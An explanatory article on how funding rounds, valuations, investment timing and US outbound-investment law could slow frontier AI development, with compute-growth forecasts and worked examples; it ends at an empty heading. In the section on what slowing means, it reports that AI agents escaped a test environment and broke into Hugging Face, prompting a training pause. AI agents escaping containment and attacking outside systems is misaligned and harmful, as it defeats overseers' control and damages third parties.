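# Funding rounds, valuations and investment timing as ways to slow AI development

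## How frontier AI development is paid for

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta run similar laboratories inside much bigger businesses. Training and running these models takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and the independent companies do not yet earn enough to pay for all the compute they have ordered. Investors, suppliers and lenders provide the rest of the money.

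That dependence suggests that risky AI development could be slowed by limiting how much money developers can get, raising what it costs them, or delaying when it arrives. Financial restraint means any such measure taken for that purpose. A stock market crash might also deprive these companies of money, but nobody would have chosen it and nobody could lift it once the danger had passed. No one seems to have published a detailed proposal to cap the size of AI developers' funding rounds or their valuations. Partial measures exist in law and in contracts, and research on finance gives some basis for guessing how a cap would work.

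The sums are large even by the standards of technology investment. The biggest private US companies raised $150 billion in 2025, beating the previous record of $92 billion set in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI*. In March 2026, OpenAI alone closed a $122 billion funding deal.

### From an investor to a training run

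A pension fund may put money it has set aside for risky, long-term investment into a venture fund, which then joins a funding round. A funding round is one sale of new shares (or of notes that convert into shares) to a group of investors on common terms. The investors sign, the company announces the total, and the investors then wire the money. Some of the promised money may come much later, in parts called tranches, which investors often pay only if the company meets a stated condition. Amazon's investment in OpenAI works this way, with $15 billion first and $35 billion to follow, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026).

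An AI company spends some of its money on researchers and a large part on compute. It either buys chips and data centres or makes a compute commitment, which is a contract to pay a cloud company for capacity over coming years. Anthropic spent just under $9 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, a little less than four times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to Rai's *Anthropic IPO*. The cloud company links many thousands of chips into a cluster, and the developer's engineers run a training job on it, typically for weeks or months. Other chips are used to answer customers' requests rather than to train new models.

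Investors in a general funding round can rarely choose which activities their money funds. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round in May, it said the money would go to safety research, more compute to meet demand for Claude, and products. A limit on the total would leave less money for the three combined, and the company's managers would decide which to cut.

If the new model sells, customers' payments help to buy the next batch of compute. OpenAI (2026) calls this loop a flywheel, in which more compute makes better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in cash to reinvest. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a similar chain from finance to infrastructure to capability to productivity, in which each stage makes the next possible but does not guarantee it. His framework is conceptual and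 he does not test it, so it can't be used to estimate how much a given cut in funding would reduce capability.

Companies often sign for compute before they have raised the money to pay for it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO at $83 per share* reports that Anthropic's leases and other agreements require it to spend about $900 billion over the coming years, $70 billion of that in the next twelve months. A cap on fundraising would therefore apply to a company that has already committed to the spending.

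### Valuations and dilution

Every round needs a share price, and the share price implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is that value before the new money comes in; the post-money valuation is the same figure plus the new money. The two together fix how much of the company the investors get:

share sold = money raised / (pre-money valuation + money raised)

Suppose a laboratory has 80 million shares and investors agree that it is worth $8 billion before they invest. Each share then costs $100. To raise $2 billion, the company issues 20 million new shares, which brings the total to 100 million shares worth $10 billion. The new investors hold 2 / (8 + 2), or 20%. A founder who owned 8 million of the original shares still owns 8 million, but her stake has fallen from 10% to 8%. This reduction is called dilution. If the investors had valued the company at only $3 billion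 beforehand, the same $2 billion would have bought 40% of it and left her with 6%. At $38 billion, it would have bought 5% and left her with 9.5%.

The formula can be rearranged to give the most a company can raise when its owners refuse to sell more than a certain share. Owners who will sell at most 20% can raise up to a quarter of the pre-money valuation, which is $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion and $750 million at $3 billion. A lower valuation can therefore shrink a round even if nobody directly limits its size.

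The price also depends on the cost of capital, the return investors require before they will fund a company. If investors expect the laboratory to be worth $20 billion in five years, with no later dilution, those who require about 15% a year can accept the example's $10 billion post-money valuation. With the same forecast, investors who require 25% a year can accept no more than about $6.6 billion, so their $2 billion has to buy 30.5% of the company.

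Rising valuations have let real companies raise far more money for a similar stake. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding, valuing the AI giant* (2026) lists Anthropic's rounds since March 2025, when it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. By the formula, that was 5.7% of the company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion, almost nineteen times as much, at a valuation of $965 billion. If all of the money bought new shares at the round's price, that was 6.7% of the company, a slightly larger share than in March 2025.

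The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post-money valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025 and $852 billion a year later. Valuations depend on whether they include the newly raised money and on which shares are counted. Press reports valued OpenAI at $730 billion when it announced its 2026 round in February and at $852 billion when the round closed in March. The difference is the $122 billion raised, and the price of the existing business had not changed. By Rai's figures, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing with employees' options and restricted stock included, and about $1.1 trillion without them.

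A share sale can also set a new valuation without raising any money for the company. In a tender offer, investors buy shares from employees or early backers, who keep the money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) mentions that OpenAI was in early talks in August 2025 about such a sale, at a possible valuation of $500 billion. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and it can include both new shares sold by the company and existing shares sold by their holders. Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares in its IPO of November 2026, while existing holders sold another 24 million and kept the proceeds.

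### Five sources of money

All of OpenAI's large raises in 2025 and 2026, and all of Anthropic's before its IPO, were private equity rounds, meaning sales of shares in a company that is not on a stock exchange. Among other developers, Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in one round before merging with his rocket company SpaceX, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion round in October 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

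Public listings began only in 2026, with SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027. A listed company can later sell more shares to anyone with a brokerage account, and the market sets its valuation every trading day.

The two independent companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, still have little debt compared with equity, at least on their own books. In March 2026, OpenAI had a credit line of about $4.7 billion and had drawn none of it. Anthropic owed $6.2 billion at the time of its IPO, according to Financial Express.

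Suppliers put in far more. In supplier financing, a chip maker or cloud company gives money or credit to a customer who then buys from it. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest $15 billion in Anthropic, in a deal that would eventually commit Anthropic to buy about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026). Amazon now owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google around 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power, and Google competes with it directly.

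Revenue, the fifth source, is the only one that no investor controls, and it is growing quickly. OpenAI took in about $2 billion a month in March 2026. Rai reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and that by the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year. Sales at that rate would cover the $70 billion of compute spending due over the next year and leave $11 billion for everything else. But Goldman Sachs analysts cited by Mint don't expect Anthropic to generate more cash in a year than it spends until 2030. Outside money will therefore probably matter for several more years, but it will matter less as revenue grows, and any scheme that relies on withholding it will become less effective.

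The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta sell no shares of their own. Their parent companies, which earn most of their money from advertising, fund them and set their budgets. Google DeepMind therefore has no funding rounds to cap or postpone, and no outside investor negotiates its valuation. The parent companies do sometimes raise money from shareholders. Alphabet, which owns Google, arranged to sell $10 billion of stock to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, according to the Miami Herald, but the sale covered only a small part of the $180 billion to $190 billion in capital spending Alphabet had planned for the year. Limits on private rounds would therefore barely affect Google, though they would heavily constrain OpenAI.

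The table shows the main OpenAI and Anthropic funding rounds of 2025 and 2026. Headlines tend to give the amount promised, which investors may pay much later. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI only in late 2025, as City AM's *Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions as LLM race accelerates* notes.

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Promised or received | Source |
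|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | Reported as raised | Music Business Worldwide |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | $300bn post-money | Promised; SoftBank finished paying late in 2025 | The Energy Mag; City AM |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn post-money | Reported as raised | Asianet Newsable |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | Includes part of the earlier Nvidia and Microsoft promise | Fortune; Music Business Worldwide |
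| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn post-money | Promised; $35bn from Amazon is conditional | OpenAI; Verdict |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn post-money | Includes $15bn that cloud companies had promised earlier | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Up to $20bn | $1.25tn | $11bn received by 6 November | Nairametrics |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3bn IPO plus $26bn private placement | $1.5tn fully diluted | About $79bn of the IPO goes to the company, the rest to selling holders | Rai; Financial Express |

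Adding these rounds to the companies' separately announced supplier deals counts some dollars twice. Anyone setting a ceiling on fundraising would first have to decide whether it applies to the promise, the payment, or the contract that the payment makes possible.

### What slowing can mean

People who want to slow AI may want different things. They may want developers to run fewer large training runs or start them later, to improve capabilities more slowly regardless of the number of runs, or to keep training at full speed but release the results later. OpenAI did something like the first in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident forced a pause in the company's own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*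 (2026). Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Training runs, capabilities and releases do not always slow together. A company that does fewer training runs may still improve its models through better methods. A company that withholds a model can still use it internally to help build the next one, so delaying releases does little about the danger that worries many researchers most, AI systems that speed up their own development. Less money most directly limits training runs, because they need compute, which costs money. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this reliance on large amounts of compute, from a very specific supply chain, as a significant source of leverage for restraining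 AI capabilities. The effect of less money on capabilities themselves is harder to judge.

Two public calls in 2026 drew attention to the subject. In one, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" published on 28 July, employees of frontier developers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now or request limits on capital. They want companies to be able to slow down together if necessary, because a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

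Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common standards and limits on unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. None of the three steps restricts how much money a company may raise. The closest measure he supports is keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which restricts an input for one country's developers (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

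In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. They do not include a cap on capital. Anthropic made its record share sale the same month.

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political writer Dave Karpf (2026) gives money a larger role in the problem. He blames a race among a few companies "to win market share and attract investor cash", and doubts that the leader of the company now winning that race should set its pace. If he is right about the cause, it is a little odd that the best-known plans for pacing AI development don't address investment.

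### Amount, price and timing

Someone who wanted to slow AI development through its funding could change how much money developers raise, what they pay for it, or when they get it. The simplest option is to limit the amount. A developer's board can choose to raise less, a fund can refuse to invest, a supplier can stop financing its own customers, and a legislature could cap how much developers raise.

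A higher cost of capital can limit funding without prohibiting anything. Investors who demand a higher return push the valuation down, lenders can charge more interest, and a government could tax the gains. The founders then have to choose between selling more of the company and raising less money.

Changing only the timing of an investment means the developer gets the same sum on the same terms, but later. Investors can split a payment into tranches and release each one after a safety test. Existing shareholders with a right of consent could delay a new round, and a securities regulator could delay a listing. Delay is the mildest of the three approaches and the easiest to reverse, but a company with plenty of cash can wait it out.

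Market conditions affect funding rounds, valuations and investment timing even when nobody intends to slow AI development. For example, OpenAI cut its autumn 2026 fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion amid doubts about AI spending. Using these methods deliberately is harder, partly because the companies that could do so may lose money. Amazon could put pressure on Anthropic as an investor and as its main cloud provider, but it would lose money on its Anthropic shares and its cloud sales.

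## How far less money would slow AI progress

An investor or supplier who withheld money from an AI developer would often take a loss, and would want to know how much doing so had delayed progress. The evidence is indirect, coming from models of how AI progress depends on compute and from earlier booms and busts in other technologies. It suggests that a long freeze on spending would slow progress considerably, but that the effect might shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

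### From money to better models

A developer uses the compute it pays for to train models and to run experiments that test researchers' new ideas. Successful experiments yield better algorithms, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute. More compute and better algorithms together produce a more capable model.

The effect of less funding can weaken at each step in this chain. A company that raises less money doesn't necessarily spend less, because its customers pay it too. A cap on fundraising wouldn't restrict the flywheel that OpenAI describes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include the same flywheel in their model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and consider it self-evident that such effects already occur inside individual AI companies.

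The amount of compute a budget buys can also change. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation each year. If a funding cut hit every developer at once, cloud companies would have spare capacity and would probably lower their prices, so developers would recover some of the lost compute. In a shortage, losing some spare cash would barely slow a company that can't get more chips or electricity at any price.

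Managers then decide how to use the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that never directly shaped a released model. If a company with that split lost half of its research compute, going from 100 units to 50, it could still spend the usual 10 units on a final run by cutting its experiments from 90 units to 40. Its next model would come out on schedule, and the lost experiments would affect only later models.

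The link from experiments to algorithms is the hardest to measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If compute prices stayed constant, matching a model that takes $100 million of compute today would cost about $33 million next year on the lowest estimate and less than $2 million on the highest. Money matters much less if the highest estimate is right, unless algorithmic progress itself depends on money.

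### A worked example

Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. A developer that doubles its compute and a developer that halves the compute its methods need have both doubled their effective compute. Its growth over a year is a product of three factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose, for illustration, that spending on compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compute per dollar by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 10.5 a year, so a tenfold gain takes about a year. If spending stops growing, the factor falls to 4.2 and the same gain takes 1.6 years. If algorithmic progress also falls to a factor of 2, because researchers have less compute for experiments, the gain takes about 2.2 years.

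The table adds two cases. In one, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as growth in compute. In the other, AI systems do much of the research and raise algorithmic progress to a factor of 10 despite the freeze.

| Illustrative case | Spending | Compute per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute, yearly factor | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
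| Spending frozen, algorithms unaffected | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms slow somewhat | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms slow in proportion | 1 | 1.4 | 1.34 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Spending frozen, AI speeds up research | 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 14 | 0.9 |

A freeze here means that a company spends the same amount each year, which would be a severe limit for one growing as fast as Anthropic. The freeze delays each tenfold gain by only seven or eight months if algorithms keep improving at full speed, but by more than two and a half years if their improvement slows in proportion to compute. Much of the disagreement about how far money drives AI progress is therefore about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

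### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI systems would reach certain milestones if compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially.

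Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute. The second, which they take from the economics of growth, describes how algorithms improve:

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that goes into experiments. The number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth of experimental compute also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the model reduces to one line:

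growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

The 3.6 years in the table come from applying the same proportionality to the example.

The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only bottleneck, so in their model a laboratory with a million more researchers but no more chips would not progress any faster. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute.

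They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute along roughly the same straight line in both families. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within each pairing of model family and test, and for 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. They estimate that a tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by only about 2.8. The line flattened a little at the top, and they don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

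The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would complete half of month-long tasks in 2029 if compute had stayed on its earlier trend, but in 2033 with OpenAI's projected spending. Completing 80% of month-long tasks would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

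AI systems have since improved faster than the seven-month trend, so these dates are probably too late. The delays may also be too long, because a slowdown in 2028 can't delay a milestone reached before then. Whitfill and colleagues also tested two changes to the model. Adding human researchers to the second equation changed the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But when they allowed the benefit of extra compute to decline at larger scales, as the flattening line suggests, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

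*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute, since many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. Developers who kept scaling up at the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained far less, closer to the amount they gained from better hardware. If that is right, a developer whose compute stops growing also loses much of the benefit of new algorithms.

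*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) takes a milder view. It predicts that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that developers would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. A funding cut would make this harder than a chip shortage would, because developers would also have less money for researchers.

### When AI systems do the research

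The proportional model fails if AI systems can find better algorithms without a matching increase in compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. This is close to asking whether AI progress could accelerate despite a spending freeze.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. Progress becomes self-sustaining when the product of three terms is greater than 1:

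return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities

If this value is above 1, each improvement in algorithms produces a model that helps find the next improvement sooner, so the growth rate rises without new money. If it is below 1, algorithms still improve, but their growth rate falls over time if compute and staff stay fixed.

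Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach the threshold. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers at AI companies. This is below the threshold, so a freeze would still slow AI progress. But they call the calculation rough and say the productivity gain from better capabilities has been increasing recently.

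If the return did pass the threshold, freezing the budget might barely slow progress. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the developer in the example would get a tenfold gain in effective compute in about ten months with a freeze and about eight without. That growth rate is plausible, since one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite already puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year across all AI development.

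Compute could still hold automated research back. An AI system that proposes a thousand experiments needs chips to run them. It may also be good at improving only some parts of training, in which case progress would speed up and then stall. For example, if a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further work on that code can at most double its speed. How well AI systems can do research with few experiments is probably the most important unknown for anyone who hopes to slow AI progress by limiting money. If they can do it well, a limit on money would have to come before they take over the research.

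### Would a stock market crash delay advanced AI?

A crash would show what happens when money becomes scarce. Forecasters and investors were already arguing about the effects of a crash before OpenAI cut its fundraising target in autumn 2026.

Those who expect a long delay point out that AI investment and staff have grown exponentially, and that compute and algorithms have improved exponentially as a result. A crash would stop the growth in investment and probably the growth in staff. It might also shift companies' remaining money away from research, because shareholders who want profits soon will prefer a customer service product to an automated AI researcher, which might earn nothing for years. Research could then fall by more than total spending.

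The main reply is that share prices can fall without investment falling. Google and Meta would still have their advertising income in a crash, so they could keep building data centres, and Google could keep training frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon might rescue the independent developers they have backed, and the American and Chinese governments might replace private money if they feared falling behind each other. This reply was stronger a few years ago, when the big technology companies spent less of their revenue on data centres and borrowed less to build them.

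Growth in compute may slow even without a crash. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. In that case, a freeze imposed in 2030 would prevent much less growth than one imposed now.

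*How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, a forum discussion, gives a more conservative estimate of revenue, under which each leading company could afford about 5 gigawatts of computing capacity in total. Google and Meta could sustain that level on their own. On the current trend, a single training system would use 5 gigawatts by 2028, so this would also be a slowdown, though far from a collapse.

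One rough guess from such discussions is that a bust might leave the largest models of 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have. In the worked example, losing two-thirds of effective compute sets AI back by about half a year if progress continues at full speed, or by 1.7 years if spending is frozen and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. A bust of that size would delay AI development but not stop it, since by the same guess the largest models of 2031 would still use roughly 70 to 130 times as much compute as the models deployed when the guess was made.

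### Evidence from earlier funding cycles

Economists have tried to find out whether research spending depends on the supply of investors' money or only on the quality of the opportunities. Supply and quality tend to rise together, because investors pay more for shares when a technology looks promising.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied research and development at American high-tech companies, including the boom of the 1990s. They modelled how a company's research spending varied with its past research, its cash flow and the money it raised by selling shares. Cash flow and share sales had significant effects on research at young companies but not at mature ones. The effects at young companies were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the boom. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the young companies in this respect and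 Google resembles the mature ones, which suggests that limits on share sales would mainly affect the independent laboratories.

*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) matched venture capital deals to 2.68 million US patents issued between 1976 and 2017 and compared recessions with normal times. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the amount invested in them by 39%. Late-stage deals did not fall significantly.

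The quality of research also fell in recessions. Patents from early-stage companies with venture backing were normally 2 percentage points more likely than other patents to be among the 1% most cited, but only 1 point more likely in recessions. Late-stage companies showed no such decline.

A recession also reduces demand for new products, which could by itself explain why investors fund fewer of them. Howell and colleagues give several reasons to think the supply of capital played a large part. Patent quality didn't fall at young companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession. Investment also fell by similar proportions in most industries, although a recession should hurt demand for consumer goods more than for new medicines. And investors moved towards companies they already owned, whose share of all deals rose by 3.4 percentage points, or 15% of its usual level.

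The covid recession of 2020 followed the same pattern. Early-stage deals fell by 34% in the four months after early March, while late-stage investment held up much better.

Taken at face value, these results suggest that an ordinary downturn would cut funding for new AI companies more than it would slow the leaders. But they may be a poor guide to companies as large as OpenAI. The amount of late-stage investment appeared to fall in recessions, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. OpenAI's March 2026 round was also larger than the total that the biggest private US companies raised in their record year, 2021. Even if investors protect their existing companies in a recession, they may be unable to find that much money for one of them.

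### Lag and catch-up

A funding cut takes time to slow AI progress. Developers have cash in the bank and contracts for future compute, builders will usually finish a nearly complete data centre, and chips a company already owns keep working.

The last of these makes a large difference. Suppose the developer in the worked example owns its chips and they never wear out. While its spending grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and chips improve by a factor of 1.4, it buys 3.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. If spending then freezes, the company's total compute still doubles in the first year. It grows by 70% in the second year and 58% in the third, and gradually approaches the 40% a year that comes from better chips. The table uses 40% from the start, as if the company rented all its compute, so it overstates the early effect of a freeze on a company that owns its chips.

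Algorithmic progress also takes time to slow. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it gets halfway to its new, slower pace within months, or a little longer once compute has slowed. Together, these delays mean that a cut in data centre construction might take a couple of years to affect capabilities, and by then new advances could have brought investors back. A measure that makes developers cut research would work sooner than one that reduces construction, because a company can cancel an experiment in a day.

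Timing also matters because investors rarely commit to an enormous expansion all at once. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute, look at the returns, and then decide whether to continue. Investors who refuse at one of these points prevent the next expansion, but a year later the developer might already have ordered the chips.

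When funding returns, developers can recover much of the progress they lost. If spending freezes for two years and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, a developer ends up with one-fourteenth of the effective compute it would have had, a delay of about 1.1 years. If spending then jumps straight back to its old path, the hardware gap closes and only the algorithmic gap remains. That gap is a factor of 2.25, or about four months of progress at the old pace. Even if algorithms had slowed in full proportion to compute, the lasting delay would be about eight months. This jump could also be more dangerous than steady growth, because two years of missed compute growth would arrive almost at once.

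A real catch-up would be slower, because chip makers and power companies that see no demand for two years don't build the factories and plants it would require. A freeze across the whole industry should therefore cause a longer delay than a freeze on one developer, since that developer could buy capacity that its rivals' demand had kept in production.

A crash might even benefit developers that still had money. They could buy compute at "cents on the dollar", as Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out, and perhaps speed up their research, although the article expects a crash to delay advanced AI overall. Earlier busts left assets that lasted for decades. Britain kept the railways that ruined investors in the 1840s, and the ducts that telecom companies dug for fibre-optic cable in the 1990s were still useful long after the companies failed. But AI data centres may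 last only three to five years, Harvard Business School economist Shane Greenstein told Transformer. Cheap second-hand compute could help developers catch up after a short freeze, but after five years most of it would be worth very little.

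## Legal limits on investment in AI developers

No government appears to have limited how much money an AI developer can raise at home. The closest law is a US rule that bans Americans from investing in some Chinese AI companies and requires them to report investments in others. The rule is meant to protect US national security and does not slow American developers. But anyone drafting a domestic limit would have to settle many of the same questions, such as which companies to cover and what counts as an investment.

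### The US outbound investment rule

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which President Joe Biden ordered in August 2023, took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule applies to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making a banned investment, and an American executive at a foreign fund may not approve one.

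The rule applies to companies tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. It covers purchases of shares, notes that convert into shares, joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign funds. It also covers loans that give the lender a share of profits or a seat on the board, but not ordinary loans.

For AI, how an investment is treated depends on what the company's system is for and how many computational operations, such as single additions or multiplications, were used to train it.

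| The Chinese company develops an AI system that | Treatment of the investment |
|---|---|
| took more than 10^25 operations to train | Banned |
| took more than 10^24 operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| is solely or intentionally for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned |
| took more than 10^23 operations to train | Investor must notify Treasury |
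| is meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Investor must notify Treasury |
| does none of these | Outside the rule |

An investor has until 30 days after the deal closes to notify Treasury, so the government learns where the money went, but the requirement doesn't delay the investment.

The rule has wide exceptions. Americans can still buy shares that trade on a stock exchange, and they can put up to $2 million into a private fund that invests in Chinese AI, or more if the fund agrees by contract not to use their money for covered deals. The exceptions for listed shares and funds do not apply if the investor gets more than the usual protections for minority shareholders. Investors could also complete deals they had committed to before the rule took effect, and Treasury can exempt any deal it considers in the national interest.

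The maximum civil penalty is now $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and Treasury can force the investor to sell.

In October 2026, Treasury announced its first civil penalty under the Outbound Investment Security Program. Amidi, a US company, had to pay $200,000 because a Chinese fund it controlled invested $92,478 in a robotics and AI company in Shanghai and nobody notified Treasury. The investment was apparently legal. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports that Treasury found it through routine monitoring of the market. Officials who can find an investment that small are unlikely to miss a $50 billion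 funding round in San Francisco.

### From thresholds to a near-total ban

Congress wrote the programme into statute in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The relevant part, the COINS Act, extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime, and to technologies such as hypersonic systems. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that nothing changed immediately because Treasury first had to write new regulations. The final regulations are due by 13 March 2027.

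The proposal Treasury published in October 2026 would drop the compute thresholds and ban covered investments in any company from the listed countries that develops an AI system, regardless of the system's capability or purpose. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" only because a September executive order told agencies to use that term. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model would count as a developer, but one that only uses a purchased model for internal work would not.

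Treasury considered a ban on the whole AI sector in 2024 but rejected it, partly because it expected the cost to the US economy to be much higher. It has since changed course on the grounds that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* reports that developers can now improve a model with synthetic data and further training after the main training run. This makes the size of the main run a less reliable sign of what the model can do.

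The department that wrote the thresholds therefore decided to drop them within two years. A government can use crude limits on investment in a rival country because it doesn't much mind stopping harmless projects there. It couldn't treat its own companies that way, so a domestic limit would still need a way to tell a frontier developer from a company that makes scheduling software.

Even the proposed ban would not cover listed shares, so a Chinese developer could still sell shares to Americans by listing them first. In *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), K&L Gates expects the ban to fall most heavily on private, venture and pre-IPO investments, and on those that come with governance rights.

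### Has the rule reduced Chinese AI funding?

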